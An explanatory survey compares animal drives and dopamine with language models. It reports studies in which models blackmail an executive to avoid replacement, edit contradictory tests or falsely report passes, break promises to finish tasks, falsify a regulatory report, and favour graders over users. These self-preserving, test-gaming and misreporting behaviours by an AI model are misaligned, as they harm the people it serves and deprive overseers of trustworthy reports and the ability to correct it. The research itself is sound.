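A prompt describing a desperate situation might not only inform a language model but also put it into a state that changes its later choices, much as an empty stomach changes an animal's. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, looked for such states in Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, such as "happy", "calm" and "desperate", and recorded its activations, the numbers the network computes for each token on the way to its output. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over its stories and subtracted the average over all the emotions. This gave them a vector, a direction in the space of activations that leads from a typical story towards, for example, a desperate one. Researchers can measure how far the model's activations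 lie along the vector, or they can steer the model by adding the vector to its activations and see what changes.

The vectors respond to what a text means. In one prompt, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams increased activity along the "terrified" vector in the network's later layers, which combine the number with the rest of the message, but made no clear difference in the early layers.

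Steering also changed the model's preferences. Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between two activities at a time from a list of 64, and converted the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They repeated this while steering the model as it read the descriptions of half the activities. The "blissful" vector raised the scores of those activities by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that had been chosen over another half the time would be chosen about 77% of the time with "blissful" steering and about 15% with "hostile" steering.

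Steering a description resembles changing κ in the model of incentive salience, because an option's value changes without any new experience of it. However, the experimenters chose which descriptions to steer. Hunger arises in the body and raises the value of food, but not of most other things, without anyone having to attach it to the food.

The best-known results come from a test in which the model plays an email assistant. It reads that the company is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of this is having an affair. Anthropic's summary of the study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), reports that an early, unreleased snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5 resorted to blackmail 22% of the time across a set of such scenarios. The released model rarely does so. A commentary, *Anthropic Found the Knob Behind You Are Absolutely Right* (2026), reports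 that steering with "desperate" raised the snapshot's rate to 72% and steering with "calm" lowered it to 0%.

Steering had similar effects on coding tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass. According to the commentary, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the experimenters increased "desperate", and fell as they increased "calm". Subtracting "calm" also made the model cheat more, with outbursts in capital letters. But when the experimenters added "desperate", the written reasoning was sometimes composed and methodical, so a reader would have had no warning.

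Stronger steering toward a state did not always produce more of the same behaviour. Moderate steering with "anger" increased blackmail, but under strong steering the model told the whole company about the affair and so lost its leverage.

The Decoder's *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior* reports that critics on social media accused Anthropic of treating technical functions as human experience. The commentary objects more narrowly that the researchers started from human emotion words, so it is hardly surprising that the vectors fall into human categories such as pleasant and unpleasant. That objection doesn't affect the steering results, since adding the vector changes behaviour whatever the vector is called. But the commentary also cites a proof by Venkatesh and Kurapath that infinitely many different vectors can have the same effect on behaviour.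 A vector that causes blackmail when someone adds it may therefore not be the cause when the model blackmails without steering.

Independent evidence for the effect in other models is mixed. *Gemotions*, a replication on Google's Gemma 4 31B, found blackmail in 86% of unsteered runs, 89% of runs steered toward "desperate" and 82% of runs steered toward "calm". The differences are in the expected direction but small, and the high unsteered rate left little room for an increase.

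### Pressure that builds and falls

*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026), a more detailed study of openly available models, found a pattern much closer to that of a drive. The researchers had three models write stories, none involving cheating, in which 50 everyday tasks, such as tuning a piano, went well or badly. They took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of story and called the resulting vector "task badness". To check it, they showed the models a sentence saying that a fix had failed for the Nth time and that the test had taken M seconds. Task badness rose with N, levelling off at around ten failures, but did not rise in the same way with M.

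They then gave Qwen3.6-27B a coding task with contradictory tests and told it not to change the tests. In the ten turns before the model cheated by editing them, task badness rose from about 3.8% to 6.1% of the overall size of the activations. In runs without cheating, it rose by only 0.2 percentage points over the matching turns. When the model cheated, task badness peaked at 6.5% just after the edit and fell to 0.8% by the end of the run, close to its level on a solvable task. In runs where the model kept failing without cheating, it was still 5.6% at the end.

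This pattern, in which something builds up, the agent acts, and it falls, resembles the one in Hull's theory. For Hull, though, the fall is itself the reward and strengthens the act that caused it. The model's weights do not change during a run, so the fall does not strengthen the act. Fischl-Lanzoni and colleagues worry that if training also rewards the cheating, it could strengthen the link between mounting pressure and cheating. That is plausible, but the training reward would then strengthen the link, and the pressure would be part of the situation in which the model learned to cheat.

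The state also influences behaviour. On a task where Qwen cheated 97% of the time, subtracting the task-badness vector at a quarter of the activations' typical size cut cheating to 39%. Subtracting a "desperation" vector at the same strength cut it to 64%, and subtracting a nostalgia vector, which should have been irrelevant, cut it to 83%. A random vector had no effect. On another task, adding the task-badness vector raised cheating from 41% to 87%. The model identified the contradiction in the tests just as often as before, but stopped attempting honest fixes sooner.

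At twice the subtracted dose, the model stopped cheating altogether, but for a bad reason. In 13 of 20 runs it repeatedly reported that the test had passed, even right after a message that it had failed. This is more like convincing a hungry animal that it has already eaten than like calming it.

These doses were about ten times larger than the natural rise before a cheat, so the natural state probably explains only part of the cheating. There is also no threshold, since 73% of the honest runs at some point reached the level at which other runs cheated. The other two models fit this account less well. In Gemma the effects were similar but weaker, and steering had no effect on a task whose instructions left it unclear whether looking at a competitor's work was forbidden. In GPT-OSS-20B, subtracting the vector reduced cheating from 18.7% to 4.0%, but adding it did not increase cheating. Task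 badness in that model was also as high in honest failures as in runs that ended in cheating.

Qwen's rising pressure doesn't have to be a lasting mood. Sofroniew and colleagues found no evidence in Claude of an emotional state that continuous activity in the network maintains. Their vectors track whichever emotion is relevant to the text at that point, such as a character's emotion when Claude is writing a story. The model can still use earlier tokens to recover that things have been going badly, so after ten failures it can work out the pressure afresh each time it reads them in its context. If someone deleted those failures, much of the pressure would presumably disappear, whereas a starving rat would still be starving even if it forgot the past week.

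### A real counter outside the model

An agent's spending limit and its remaining tokens are real quantities, and running out of either stops the work. There is little evidence about how agents behave as they approach these limits. Anthropic gives one example, from deep in a coding session, in which the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noticed that it was using up its token budget. The example does not show whether this state changed the agent's behavior. The vector also responded when the model remarked on the budget, so here too the shortage may have had its effect through text.

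Other agents fail to regulate a limit that does affect them. *HarnessBank* (2026), a paper on software that repairs its own agents, describes Qwen models that reason until their budget runs out and then end the turn without an answer. This was the main failure in four of the six kinds of task. The software helped by switching off extended reasoning after an overrun. On one set of coding problems, a budget 16 times larger did not bring the same improvement. A thirsty animal slows its own water loss and looks for a drink, but these agents needed the software to regulate their reasoning.

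Su (2026), in *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, compared prompts that offered incentives in words with a policy that allocated real resources, in 240 runs with two models and 60 tasks. The prompts had no detectable effect on success. The policy raised success on the hardest tasks from 60% to 100%, at 4.8 times the cost. Su does not claim that the agents have needs, and the result gives no reason to. The resources Su means, such as a stronger model or more time to think, make an agent more capable whether or not it wants them. Extra food can also make a rat stronger, but psychologists infer hunger from what the rat will do to get food.

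It is possible to engineer a counter that behaves more like a bodily variable. Sharma (2026), in *Gubernaut*, describes a controller that sits outside the language model and keeps a number for "arousal". A small model rates each incoming message for intensity I, from 0 to 1, and for valence v, from −1 for hostile to +1 for friendly. The controller then applies

arousal ← arousal + g × I × max(0, −v) − d,

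and keeps the result within fixed limits. Sharma, who developed the system, does not publish the constants g and d. With invented values of 0.5 and 0.1, a fully hostile message of intensity 0.8 adds 0.3, so three of them take arousal from 0 to 0.9, and each friendly message then removes 0.1. When arousal is high, the controller tells the language model to answer the evidence and not the hostility, and it also makes the model's choice of words less random.

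This number drifts back to a baseline without any instruction, but only when a new message arrives. Part of its effect is also automatic, since the controller reduces the randomness whatever the text says. Sharma tested the controller on four language models and used the same four as judges, so in four of the 16 combinations a model judged its own replies. The judges rated the regulated agents calmer in 15 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 13. But the unregulated agents had no instruction to stay calm, so the comparison can't show whether the counter did any more than a fixed sentence in the prompt would have. Sharma offers the recovery after an apology as the clearest evidence for the system, but the formula itself lowers arousal at that point. Nothing bad happens to the agent if arousal stays high, and any harm would be to the person talking to it.

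### Enough, and too much

Bodily needs can also be satisfied. A rat stops drinking once it has had enough water, and in Keramati and Gutkin's model, a meal that overshoots the set point has negative value. Whether a language model has anything like satiation matters for power-seeking, because an agent that stops when it has enough is much less worrying than one that keeps acquiring more.

Once food was plentiful and the population had reached its cap of 60, the Sugarscape agents running on GPT-4.1-mini settled in the rich patches. Those running on GPT-4o kept exploring, although moving used twice as much energy as staying still. Exploring when they already had plenty of energy wasn't a mistake, however, because the simulation has no penalty for excess energy.

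*BioBlue* (Pihlakas and Kuriakose, 2025) penalized excess in a task where Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini had to hold a level near a target of 100 for 100 steps. At each step the model chose how much to add, and a random change then moved the level, lowering it by about 1 on average. The model received a point for each unit it added, but once the level was more than 10 away from the target, it also lost 10 points for every unit of distance. The points were only numbers in the prompt, and no training took place. Each model did ten runs, with the full history of the current run in its context.

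Both models mostly succeeded when they had one level to hold at its target. When they had two independent levels, they often did well for dozens of steps and then let one rise far above its target. In one run, GPT-4o mini added 15, 20, 25, 30 and 35 to the second level starting at step 31, and its additions kept rising, with a few interruptions, to 325 at step 99. That last addition earned 325 points and came with a penalty of almost 110,000. The run ended with the second level 10,978 above its target and the first only 3 above, so the model was still following the rule for the first level while ignoring it for the second.

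Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest that the models may fall back on maximising when unsure, that training may have favoured simple sums of rewards, that the activations may drift during a long and repetitive task, or that the models may come to imitate their own earlier answers. The rising series fits imitation best. There was no limit on how much the model could add, so a maximiser had no reason to go up by five at a time, but a text predictor that had just read 15, 20, 25 would probably continue with 30. In another of GPT-4o mini's runs, the additions climbed to 10 and came down again, which a maximiser wouldn't do either.

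Another task let models divide up to ten units per step between two totals, with diminishing returns and a penalty for imbalance. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku gave all ten units to the same total from step 11 to the end, by which time each step earned about 1 point and incurred a penalty of 460. Telling the models that they needed to balance the totals helped, but some runs still failed. These failures could be due to maximising or repetition, because under the cap both lead to the same allocation at every step. Hiding the history and showing only the current levels, which are enough to do the task, could separate the two explanations, because the model would have no earlier allocations to copy.

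Both models date from 2024 and were small even then, so the failure may be rare in current ones, but the reason it was possible is likely to last. An animal that overeats gets full, and fullness makes the next mouthful less attractive. For a language model, "too much" is a piece of information in the context, and its influence on the next answer competes with that of everything else there, including the model's own last twenty answers.

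### The salt test on a model

Suppose someone reruns the salt-lever experiment on a language-model agent. The context contains 50 entries in which lever A appeared, followed by a painfully salty squirt, and 50 in which lever B appeared, followed by sugar water. Another line reads "Sodium: normal". When the levers appear, the agent goes to B and avoids A. The experimenter then changes the sodium line to "Sodium: dangerously low".

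A capable model would very probably go to lever A at once. Like the rats, it would do so before any new experience of the brine, and its weights would be unchanged, so relearning could not explain the choice. Its interest in sugar would probably stay the same. A graded version might work too, since changing one number in the Tylenol prompt was enough to move the "terrified" vector.

The model resembles the rats less than it seems to. The rats' response to salt deficiency was innate, whereas the model has had the chance to learn that salt helps, from medical texts and probably from accounts of this experiment. If the experimenter replaced salt with an invented substance, the prompt would have to state that the substance cures the deficiency, and the model would then be applying a rule it had just been given.

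A model that reads the line and concludes that it needs salt is also choosing deliberately, so its change of mind resembles the process that was slow to adjust in the rats. The drugs removed sodium from the rats' bodies, but the line can be false, since the agent has no sodium to lose. Another sentence saying that this is a game, or that the agent should ignore the sodium reading, might undo the effect.

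Steering would make a better test. The experimenter would leave "Sodium: normal" in place, build a vector from stories about characters who badly need salt, and add it to the activations while the levers appear. Nothing in the text would then give the agent a reason to change its choice. To pass, the agent would have to choose lever A more often, keep ignoring a lever that brings nothing, and give up some sugar to get the brine. Starting to talk about salt would not be enough. In 2024 Anthropic amplified a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in an earlier Claude model, and according to *Anthropic Found the Knob Behind You Are Absolutely Right* the model worked the bridge into every answer, which is little evidence that it wanted a bridge. If the agent met all three conditions, the vector would be acting on the value of a cue in roughly the way that κ does, although an experimenter would still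 have had to add it.

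## Dopamine, training reward and value signals inside models

In a rat, dopamine seems to help turn an appetite into attraction to a cue. Its obvious counterpart in a language model is training reward, because both follow good outcomes and affect later behaviour. But people use "reward" for several things, and training reward is only one of them.

### Pursuing, teaching and energizing

A sugar pellet is a reward because a rat goes after it. A prediction error is a teaching signal, which changes what the rat does next time. The brain also has signals that make an animal pursue a reward more vigorously in the moment, which is probably how amphetamine made rats press more during the sound associated with sugar. Neuroscientists dispute how much dopamine contributes to learning and how much to immediate pursuit. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic Dopamine Drives Conditioned Responding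 Beyond Its Role in Learning*, argue that brief bursts of dopamine both teach an animal to respond to a cue and drive the response itself.

Training reward only teaches. Grading software computes it after an attempt, and the model never sees the number unless somebody also writes it into the context. In a common method called group relative policy optimization, the model answers the same question several times. The software then gives each answer an advantage, which sets how strongly the algorithm will push that answer's probability up or down:

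A = (R − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group.

Suppose four answers score 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0, each correct answer gets only +0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73. A rare success is therefore reinforced more strongly than a routine one, and a single correct answer out of sixteen would get +3.87. When all four answers are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

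This closely resembles a prediction error, which is also large for a surprise and zero for an outcome the animal fully expected. But the rat has its expectation before the food arrives, whereas the software calculates the group's average after the answers are written, and the model cannot see the other answers while writing one. The rat's error also changes from moment to moment, while the simplest group method applies a single number to the whole answer. If a correct 2,000-token solution includes a false start, the update makes the false start more likely too, although such accidents tend to cancel out over many answers.

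Other methods come closer to the dopamine formula. Proximal policy optimization usually trains an extra network, the critic, to predict the final score from each point in an answer. This prediction corresponds to V in the formula, but developers don't normally run the critic after training.

Rewards of different sizes can have the same effect on training. Scores of 10, 0, 0 and 0 give exactly the same advantages as 1, 0, 0 and 0 or 101, 100, 100 and 100. In ordinary use, a model usually receives no score, so nobody could raise its training reward the way amphetamine raised the rats' dopamine. If something energizes a language-model agent's pursuit, it has to be in the weights, the context or the activations they produce.

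### Reward as teacher and reward as goal

Alex Turner, who helped develop shard theory, argued in 2022 that a system trained by reinforcement learning would generally learn from reward without coming to value it above all else, much as a pupil can learn from marks without caring about them.

Turner's example was a machine whose trainer presses a button whenever the machine puts trash in a can. Each press strengthens whatever the network was computing when it succeeded, such as recognising trash and moving towards it. Computations about the button are strengthened only if they helped to choose the action, and early in training the machine has none. A more capable machine might later learn what the button does. But if it already has the goal of clearing up trash, it has a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would train it to press buttons instead of clearing up trash.

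Turner argued that selecting for high reward need not produce systems that want high reward, because training selects equally for everything that correlates with reward. If a system gets its reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favours seeking red objects as much as seeking reward. Similarly, evolution selected people for passing on their genes, but most people spend little of their day trying to do that.

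*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question about this argument, reports that the writer Gwern disagreed, arguing that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Gwern is clearly right about systems that plan by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward, but Turner was writing about policy-gradient methods without such planning, which are closer to how developers usually train language models.

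Pre-training is a bigger problem for the argument. Turner's machine starts without any idea of reward, but a language model has been trained on text about graders, benchmarks and cheating before its first reinforcement update. It may already write "the tests probably check for this" while working on a task, and if that thought helps it score, the update strengthens it. Turner has since accepted this point and considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022, but he still doesn't expect ordinary training to produce models that try to control the reward signal itself.

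### Models that work for the grader

Some trained models reason about their scores. In a 2026 post for OpenAI, Schoen and Nitishinskaya reported that the company's o3 and newer models reasoned more about how they were being graded or overseen as capabilities training went on. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that awareness of being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6% between two checkpoints (saved versions of a model) from such a training run.

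A model can reason about a grader without working for its approval. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical forum post, questions whether the published transcripts support the researchers' interpretation. A reply, apparently from one of the researchers, says that successful reward hacking (getting a high score by cheating) remained very rare over the same stretch of training. So a better test would be to change what the model believes about the grader and see whether its behaviour changes.

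In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with four o3 checkpoints that had received no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each checkpoint on invented documents, such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

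The conflict between the two parties matters because, without it, a model may assume that both have the same preferences. In an early experiment without such a conflict, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned from the documents that EU law favoured a certain style. It inferred that the leadership must want that style too, and adopted it. A model told only about the grader's taste might similarly infer that users share it.

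On average across 14 coding evaluations, the later checkpoints favored the grader more strongly over users, OpenAI's leadership and the fictional EU law. The balance among those three changed comparatively little. On two of the four main evaluations, the shift toward the grader was small and the evidence was mixed.

The researchers then set honesty against finishing the task. A supervisor asked the model to promise not to use a certain editing tool, and the model could complete the work only by breaking the promise. The late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewarded completion and leaders who wanted honesty, and 9% of the time when they described the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the rates were 40% and 24%. The odds of a broken promise were about 68 times as high with the first set of documents as with the second for the late checkpoint, and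 about twice as high for the early one. Before it read any documents, the late checkpoint had broken the promise at close to the 87% rate, so by default it behaved roughly as it did when it believed that the grader wanted the task finished.

This is good evidence that the late checkpoint acted to satisfy the grader, at least on tasks like these, and a second test, in which the model could falsify a regulatory report, gave a similar result. But the evidence comes from one training run, and the released o3 had further training. Fine-tuning on millions of words of invented documents may also change more than the intended belief. Results from two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tests support the general pattern. On one choice of coding style, the average shift towards the grader's preference was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in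 the original. In Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points in the cheating version and 2 in the original.

These findings are consistent with Turner's account of how reward works, because the update strengthened reasoning that earned high scores, and some of that reasoning was about graders. But the findings make the account less reassuring, since a teaching signal can produce a model that pursues approval. Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it values approval for itself or as a means to something else. Doing what a grader likes is also much milder than taking over the scoring software.

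The model has come to pursue a grader's approval, much as an animal pursues a food pellet, but its pursuit depends on what it believes the grader will approve. Documents that change this belief can redirect the model's behavior even if graders score exactly as before. The model may also keep seeking approval in ordinary use, when there is no grader.

### "Value neurons" and "dopamine neurons"

Training reward stays outside the model, but the network could contain signals that predict it. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026) looks for such signals in several openly available models. The paper's "neurons" are single coordinates of the hidden state, the list of activations that one layer passes to the next.

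To find value neurons, Xu and colleagues trained a probe, a small separate network that reads the model's hidden state and predicts whether the model will answer correctly. Training shrinks the difference between successive predictions V during the answer, γV(now) − V(before), where γ is a discount factor. It also shrinks the difference between the last prediction and the result, r − V(last), where r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. They then ranked the coordinates of the hidden state by the size of their weights in the probe and removed the lowest-ranked ones. With only 1% of the coordinates left, the probe still predicted success about as well as before.

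However, the probe did not predict success very well before the model had written anything. Xu and colleagues measured this by AUC, the chance that the probe gives a higher value to a question the model will get right than to one it will get wrong, so guessing gives 0.5. The probe's AUC at that point averaged 0.67 over four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone gave 0.62, and for the smallest model it beat the probe on both benchmarks. At the end of the answer, the probe's AUC was mostly above 0.8.

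Xu and colleagues got their most striking result by setting value neurons to zero, one layer at a time, in a 7-billion-weight Qwen model. The model normally gets 75.2% on MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style maths problems. They compared the effect with that of zeroing the same number of neurons chosen either at random or by Wanda, a general method for finding the most important parts of a network.

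| Layer | Value neurons zeroed | Random neurons zeroed | Wanda's choice zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |
| Average | 20.3% | 74.6% | 65.8% |

Neurons that a similar probe had picked for predicting the next token made no difference either, with an average of 76.4%. The model's performance therefore depends heavily on the value neurons, but perhaps not because they carry value. A model that gets 1.2% of the problems right may have lost the ability to write a coherent solution.

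In tests by Xu and colleagues, zeroing the layer-2 value neurons cut accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, from 93.0% to 52.8%, and on the ARC reasoning benchmark from 82.2% to 66.2%. They tried to rule out general damage to the model by also testing factual recall. Accuracy rose from 42.6% to 46.2% on one set of factual questions and fell from 27.2% to 24.2% on another.

This does show that the model could still retrieve facts. But a factual answer may take five tokens, while a maths solution may take several hundred. If the damage added a 0.3% chance at each token of an error that makes the answer wrong, about 98.5% of five-token answers would avoid such an error, but only about 41% of 300-token solutions would. General damage could therefore ruin maths while leaving factual recall almost intact. Long answers that need little reasoning, such as copying out a passage, would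 make a fairer comparison.

To search for dopamine neurons, Xu and colleagues trained a second probe on a different target. They split each solution into paragraphs and had the model complete the solution several times from the end of each paragraph. They used the fraction of correct completions to estimate the chance of success at that point. If a paragraph raised this estimate from 20% to 70%, the prediction error was about +0.5. The probe learned to predict these errors from the hidden state, and again a small share of the coordinates was enough.

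One coordinate, number 1517 in layer 5, peaked in the published examples when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. The overall relationship was much weaker. Even when Xu and colleagues kept only paragraphs with errors larger than 0.3 in either direction, the rank correlation between predicted and estimated errors averaged only 0.28 across the layers of the 7-billion-weight model. When they lowered the cutoff to 0.1, the average fell to 0.15.

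The signal was still useful for search. At the end of each paragraph, the model wrote four possible continuations, and the software kept the one that the probe scored highest. With this method, average MATH500 accuracy over three models was 72.3%, compared with 66.1% for choosing a continuation at random and 67.3% for choosing by the model's own estimate of whether a candidate was correct. The gain over random choice varied a lot between models, and on one it was 2.3 points, from 77.3% to 79.6%.

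Xu and colleagues describe their zeroing experiments as preliminary, because a probe trained on other answers might pick different neurons, and some of the chosen neurons may just have unusually large activations. They haven't tested models above 32 billion weights or tasks without a clear score. They also say that the names refer to similar computational roles and don't establish a biological correspondence.

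### Predicting success is not "wanting"

These experiments don't show that the signals train the model. The signals change no weights when the model is in use, and during training the updates came from the external score. Xu and colleagues suggest using the dopamine probe's output as an extra training reward, but it would then help train the model only because developers had set it up to do so. The value neurons also seem to exist before reinforcement learning. The top 1% in the base model and in a reinforcement-trained version overlapped by 28%, compared with 0.5% for random sets, so pre-training probably produced much of the pattern.

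An energizing role is harder to rule out. Rats without dopamine stop making an effort to eat, and a model without its value neurons might fail at maths because it stops trying. We can't tell from accuracy alone whether the model gave up or lost track of its reasoning. We would need to know whether the damaged model wrote shorter answers, abandoned hard problems sooner, or could still solve them when made to continue. The search result doesn't help, because software outside the model chose among the continuations.

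The experiments never varied how much a correct answer mattered, so there is no evidence that the signals respond to need. An easy test would be to tell the model that the answer to one problem will decide whether a bridge is safe and that nobody will read the answer to another. If the signal differs between the two problems when the chance of success is the same, it contains more than a forecast of success.

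A forecast of success does not measure how much anyone wants to succeed. A student can be sure of solving 7 + 5 without wanting to do it, while a gambler may badly want a jackpot with odds of a million to one. In the value probe's training, every correct answer is worth 1, so expected reward equals the chance of success. In animals, wanting can change without new learning. The salt-starved rats were attracted to the lever even though they had learned nothing new about what it would bring. A "wanting" signal in a model would likewise have to change how the model pursues something without changing what it expects to get.

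Han, Chalmers and Izmailov (2026) describe a signal in *Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* that is a somewhat better candidate, because it affects much more than the task it came from. They trained models in a maze of emotionally neutral emoji, rewarding them for reaching one emoji and punishing them for reaching another, and extracted a vector for each outcome. Steering with the punishment vector made models describe themselves more negatively, backtrack, refuse requests and express doubt. It had these effects even in models that had not been trained on the maze, which suggests that the training used a distinction the models already had.

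They interpret the signal as an estimate of how well things are going for the model's goals, so it might track success without motivating the model to pursue anything. The effects largely persisted when they replaced reinforcement learning with training on examples, so the effects don't depend on training reward in particular. In a comment on *How's it going*, a summary of the work, Han doubted that the models "like" the rewarded emoji outside the maze, but had not studied this rigorously. Testing whether steering makes a model go out of its way to reach that emoji would be more informative about "wanting".

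### A test for "wanting"

The nearest existing experiments steer what a model represents about grading. *Steering towards "automated grading" degrades alignment* reports that subtracting an "automated grading" vector made a model more likely to play a game fairly and to give a better answer that would score lower. Adding the vector made the model think more about cheating in the game, but it did not cheat more. Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that steering Claude Fable 5 against its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Subtracting the vector and steering Claude may both have only weakened the model's belief that a grader was there. That could change the behaviour even of a model that works only for the grade, just as a student who works only for marks will relax on hearing that nobody will mark the essay.

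A test for "wanting" has to separate the pull of an object from beliefs about it. One design could follow the rat experiment with the sugar sound. In some episodes, an agent learns that filing a certain form earns extra computing credits. In others, it learns that a blue banner comes before credits that arrive whatever it does, and that a green banner comes before nothing. The experimenter looks for activations that distinguish the blue banner from the green one. In the test, the form and the blue banner appear together for the first time, filing the form no longer earns credits, and the experimenter amplifies those activations.

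The experimenter mainly measures how often the agent files the form and how much progress on its assigned work it gives up to do so. In separate copies of the same run, with the same amplification, the experimenter asks the agent how many credits the form will bring and how useful they would be. If the agent files more often but gives the same answers, the signal has increased pursuit of the credits without increasing their stated worth. The increase in filing should occur around the blue banner but not the green one, and should not extend to a form that brings something unrelated. An equally large random vector should not have this effect.

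If the agent also starts to predict 50 credits where it used to predict 5, amplifying the signal has probably changed its beliefs, which would make filing more forms sensible. If it files more of every kind of form, the signal has made it more active in general.

Stated predictions are the weak point of the design. Højmark and colleagues found models that recognised a choice between user and grader as a test and picked the answer they thought the testers wanted. Models may also fail to report what their networks represent. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, models' ratings of their own confidence before answering had an average AUC of 0.52, compared with 0.67 for probes of their hidden states. The experimenter should therefore also train a probe, before the test, to estimate how many credits the agent expects. If amplification raised the probe's estimate while the agent's stated prediction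 stayed at 5, the extra forms could still come from an ordinary change of belief that the agent didn't report.

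## Learning in training and learning within a context

The agent in the banner test can learn what the blue banner means only from text in its context, because its weights stay fixed. A rat learns what a sound means through lasting changes in its brain. It keeps learning this way all its life, so its tendencies grow and fade with use. How worrying a bad tendency is in a language-model agent depends partly on whether it also grows and fades with use.

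### How responses fade in animals

Suppose a rat responds at full strength to a light that signals food, and then the food stops coming. If prediction-error learning moves the strength of the response a fifth of the way toward each new outcome, the response falls to 80% of full strength after one unrewarded trial, 64% after two, and about 11% (0.8¹⁰) after ten. Psychologists call this decline extinction. By the same rule, ten rewarded trials would take a new response from nothing to 89%. Repeated exposure to an addictive drug can cause a further change, called incentive sensitization, in which drug cues trigger more and more "wanting".

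The 11% describes what the rat does just after extinction, but the rat remembers more than its behavior shows. *The computational nature of memory modification* explains that researchers widely reject the idea that extinction erases the original learning, because the response can come back without new training. It may return after a delay (spontaneous recovery), after the animal gets the food or shock again without the cue (reinstatement), or when the animal goes back to the place where it first learned the response (renewal). According to *Extinction context is learned by pigeons, not given by the environment*, experimenters have found renewal in people, rodents and pigeons, with rewards as well as punishments.

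A common explanation is that extinction leaves the old association in place and adds a new one that inhibits it. *Explaining the Return of Fear with Revised Rescorla-Wagner Models* attributes spontaneous recovery to the decay of this inhibition. The rat might have 100 units of attraction to the light and 89 of inhibition, which gives a response of 11. If half the inhibition wore off during a month's rest, the response would rise to about 55 without any food.

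### What fixed weights change

Suppose that in 30% of runs an agent uses a password it comes across, although the password never gets it anything. If the same cue appears in eleven fresh contexts, with the same surrounding text and settings, the agent is as likely to use the password in the eleventh as in the first. The runs differ only because the software picks tokens partly at random.

A rat with the same starting tendency would soon give up. If its chance of responding began at 30% and fell by a fifth after every unrewarded trial, it would make, on average, 0.3 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 1.5 futile responses in its whole life. The agent would average 30 in its first hundred runs and 300 in its first thousand.

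Fixed weights also stop the tendency from growing. Even if the password turns out to be useful, the agent is no more likely to use the next one it finds in a fresh context, so the escalation seen in addiction has no direct counterpart here.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that safety testing relies on this stability. Evaluators examine a fixed model, and their findings remain valid until the developer updates it. But a bad tendency they miss will also persist during use. Somebody has to notice it and retrain the model, or keep the agent from encountering the cue that triggers it.

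Even further training doesn't guarantee extinction. When a rat expects food and gets none, the negative prediction error weakens its response. In group relative policy optimization, attempts that all score the same provide no learning signal, so if they all use the password and fail, the tendency to use it doesn't change. It weakens only if attempts that use the password score worse than attempts that don't, so a useless but harmless tendency can persist through a lot of training. Training with a critic is more like the rat's learning, because a critic that predicted success produces a negative error when the reward stops, at least until its predictions fall.

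### Learning through activity alone

A network with fixed weights can still learn, because its activity can carry a record of what has happened. Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) gave the best-known demonstration in *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system*. They built a recurrent network, one whose activity at each step feeds into the next, and gave it a series of gambling problems. In each problem, the network repeatedly chose between two options that gave rewards with different probabilities. It received its last action and reward as inputs. During training, an algorithm adjusted the weights using prediction errors, which stood in for dopamine.

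Wang and colleagues then fixed the weights and gave the network new problems. It tried both options and gradually settled on the better one, about as efficiently as standard algorithms designed for such problems. The network found the better option faster if it had trained on problems where a good left option always meant a bad right one.

The network had also learned to adjust faster to each outcome when the payoffs were fluctuating than when they were stable, as people do, and about 37% of its units tracked how volatile the payoffs were. Slow training had produced a network that learned quickly within a problem, at a rate orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used in training. The comparison is loose because the training rate scales changes to the weights, while the rate within a problem describes how far an outcome shifts the network's choices.

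Wang and colleagues propose that dopamine trains the prefrontal cortex, a region involved in planning and decisions, in the same way. In one simulation, their network matched the choices of monkeys picking between two targets for juice. Many of its units also encoded the last action, the last reward and the current value of a choice, as neurons in the monkeys' prefrontal cortex do. But NeuWrite West's *How the brain learns to learn* notes that Wang and colleagues did not show that the brain works this way.

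If the brain learns as Wang and colleagues' network does, an animal learns slowly through changes in its synapses and quickly through changes in its activity. A language model's in-context learning resembles the fast kind, but its slow learning stops when training ends, while an animal's continues for life. Wang and colleagues' training setup also favored learning from reward unusually strongly, because the network received the reward as an input at every step and could do well on a new problem only by using it. A language model usually doesn't receive its own score as an input, so whether it learns from rewards in its context has to be tested.

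### Rewards in the context

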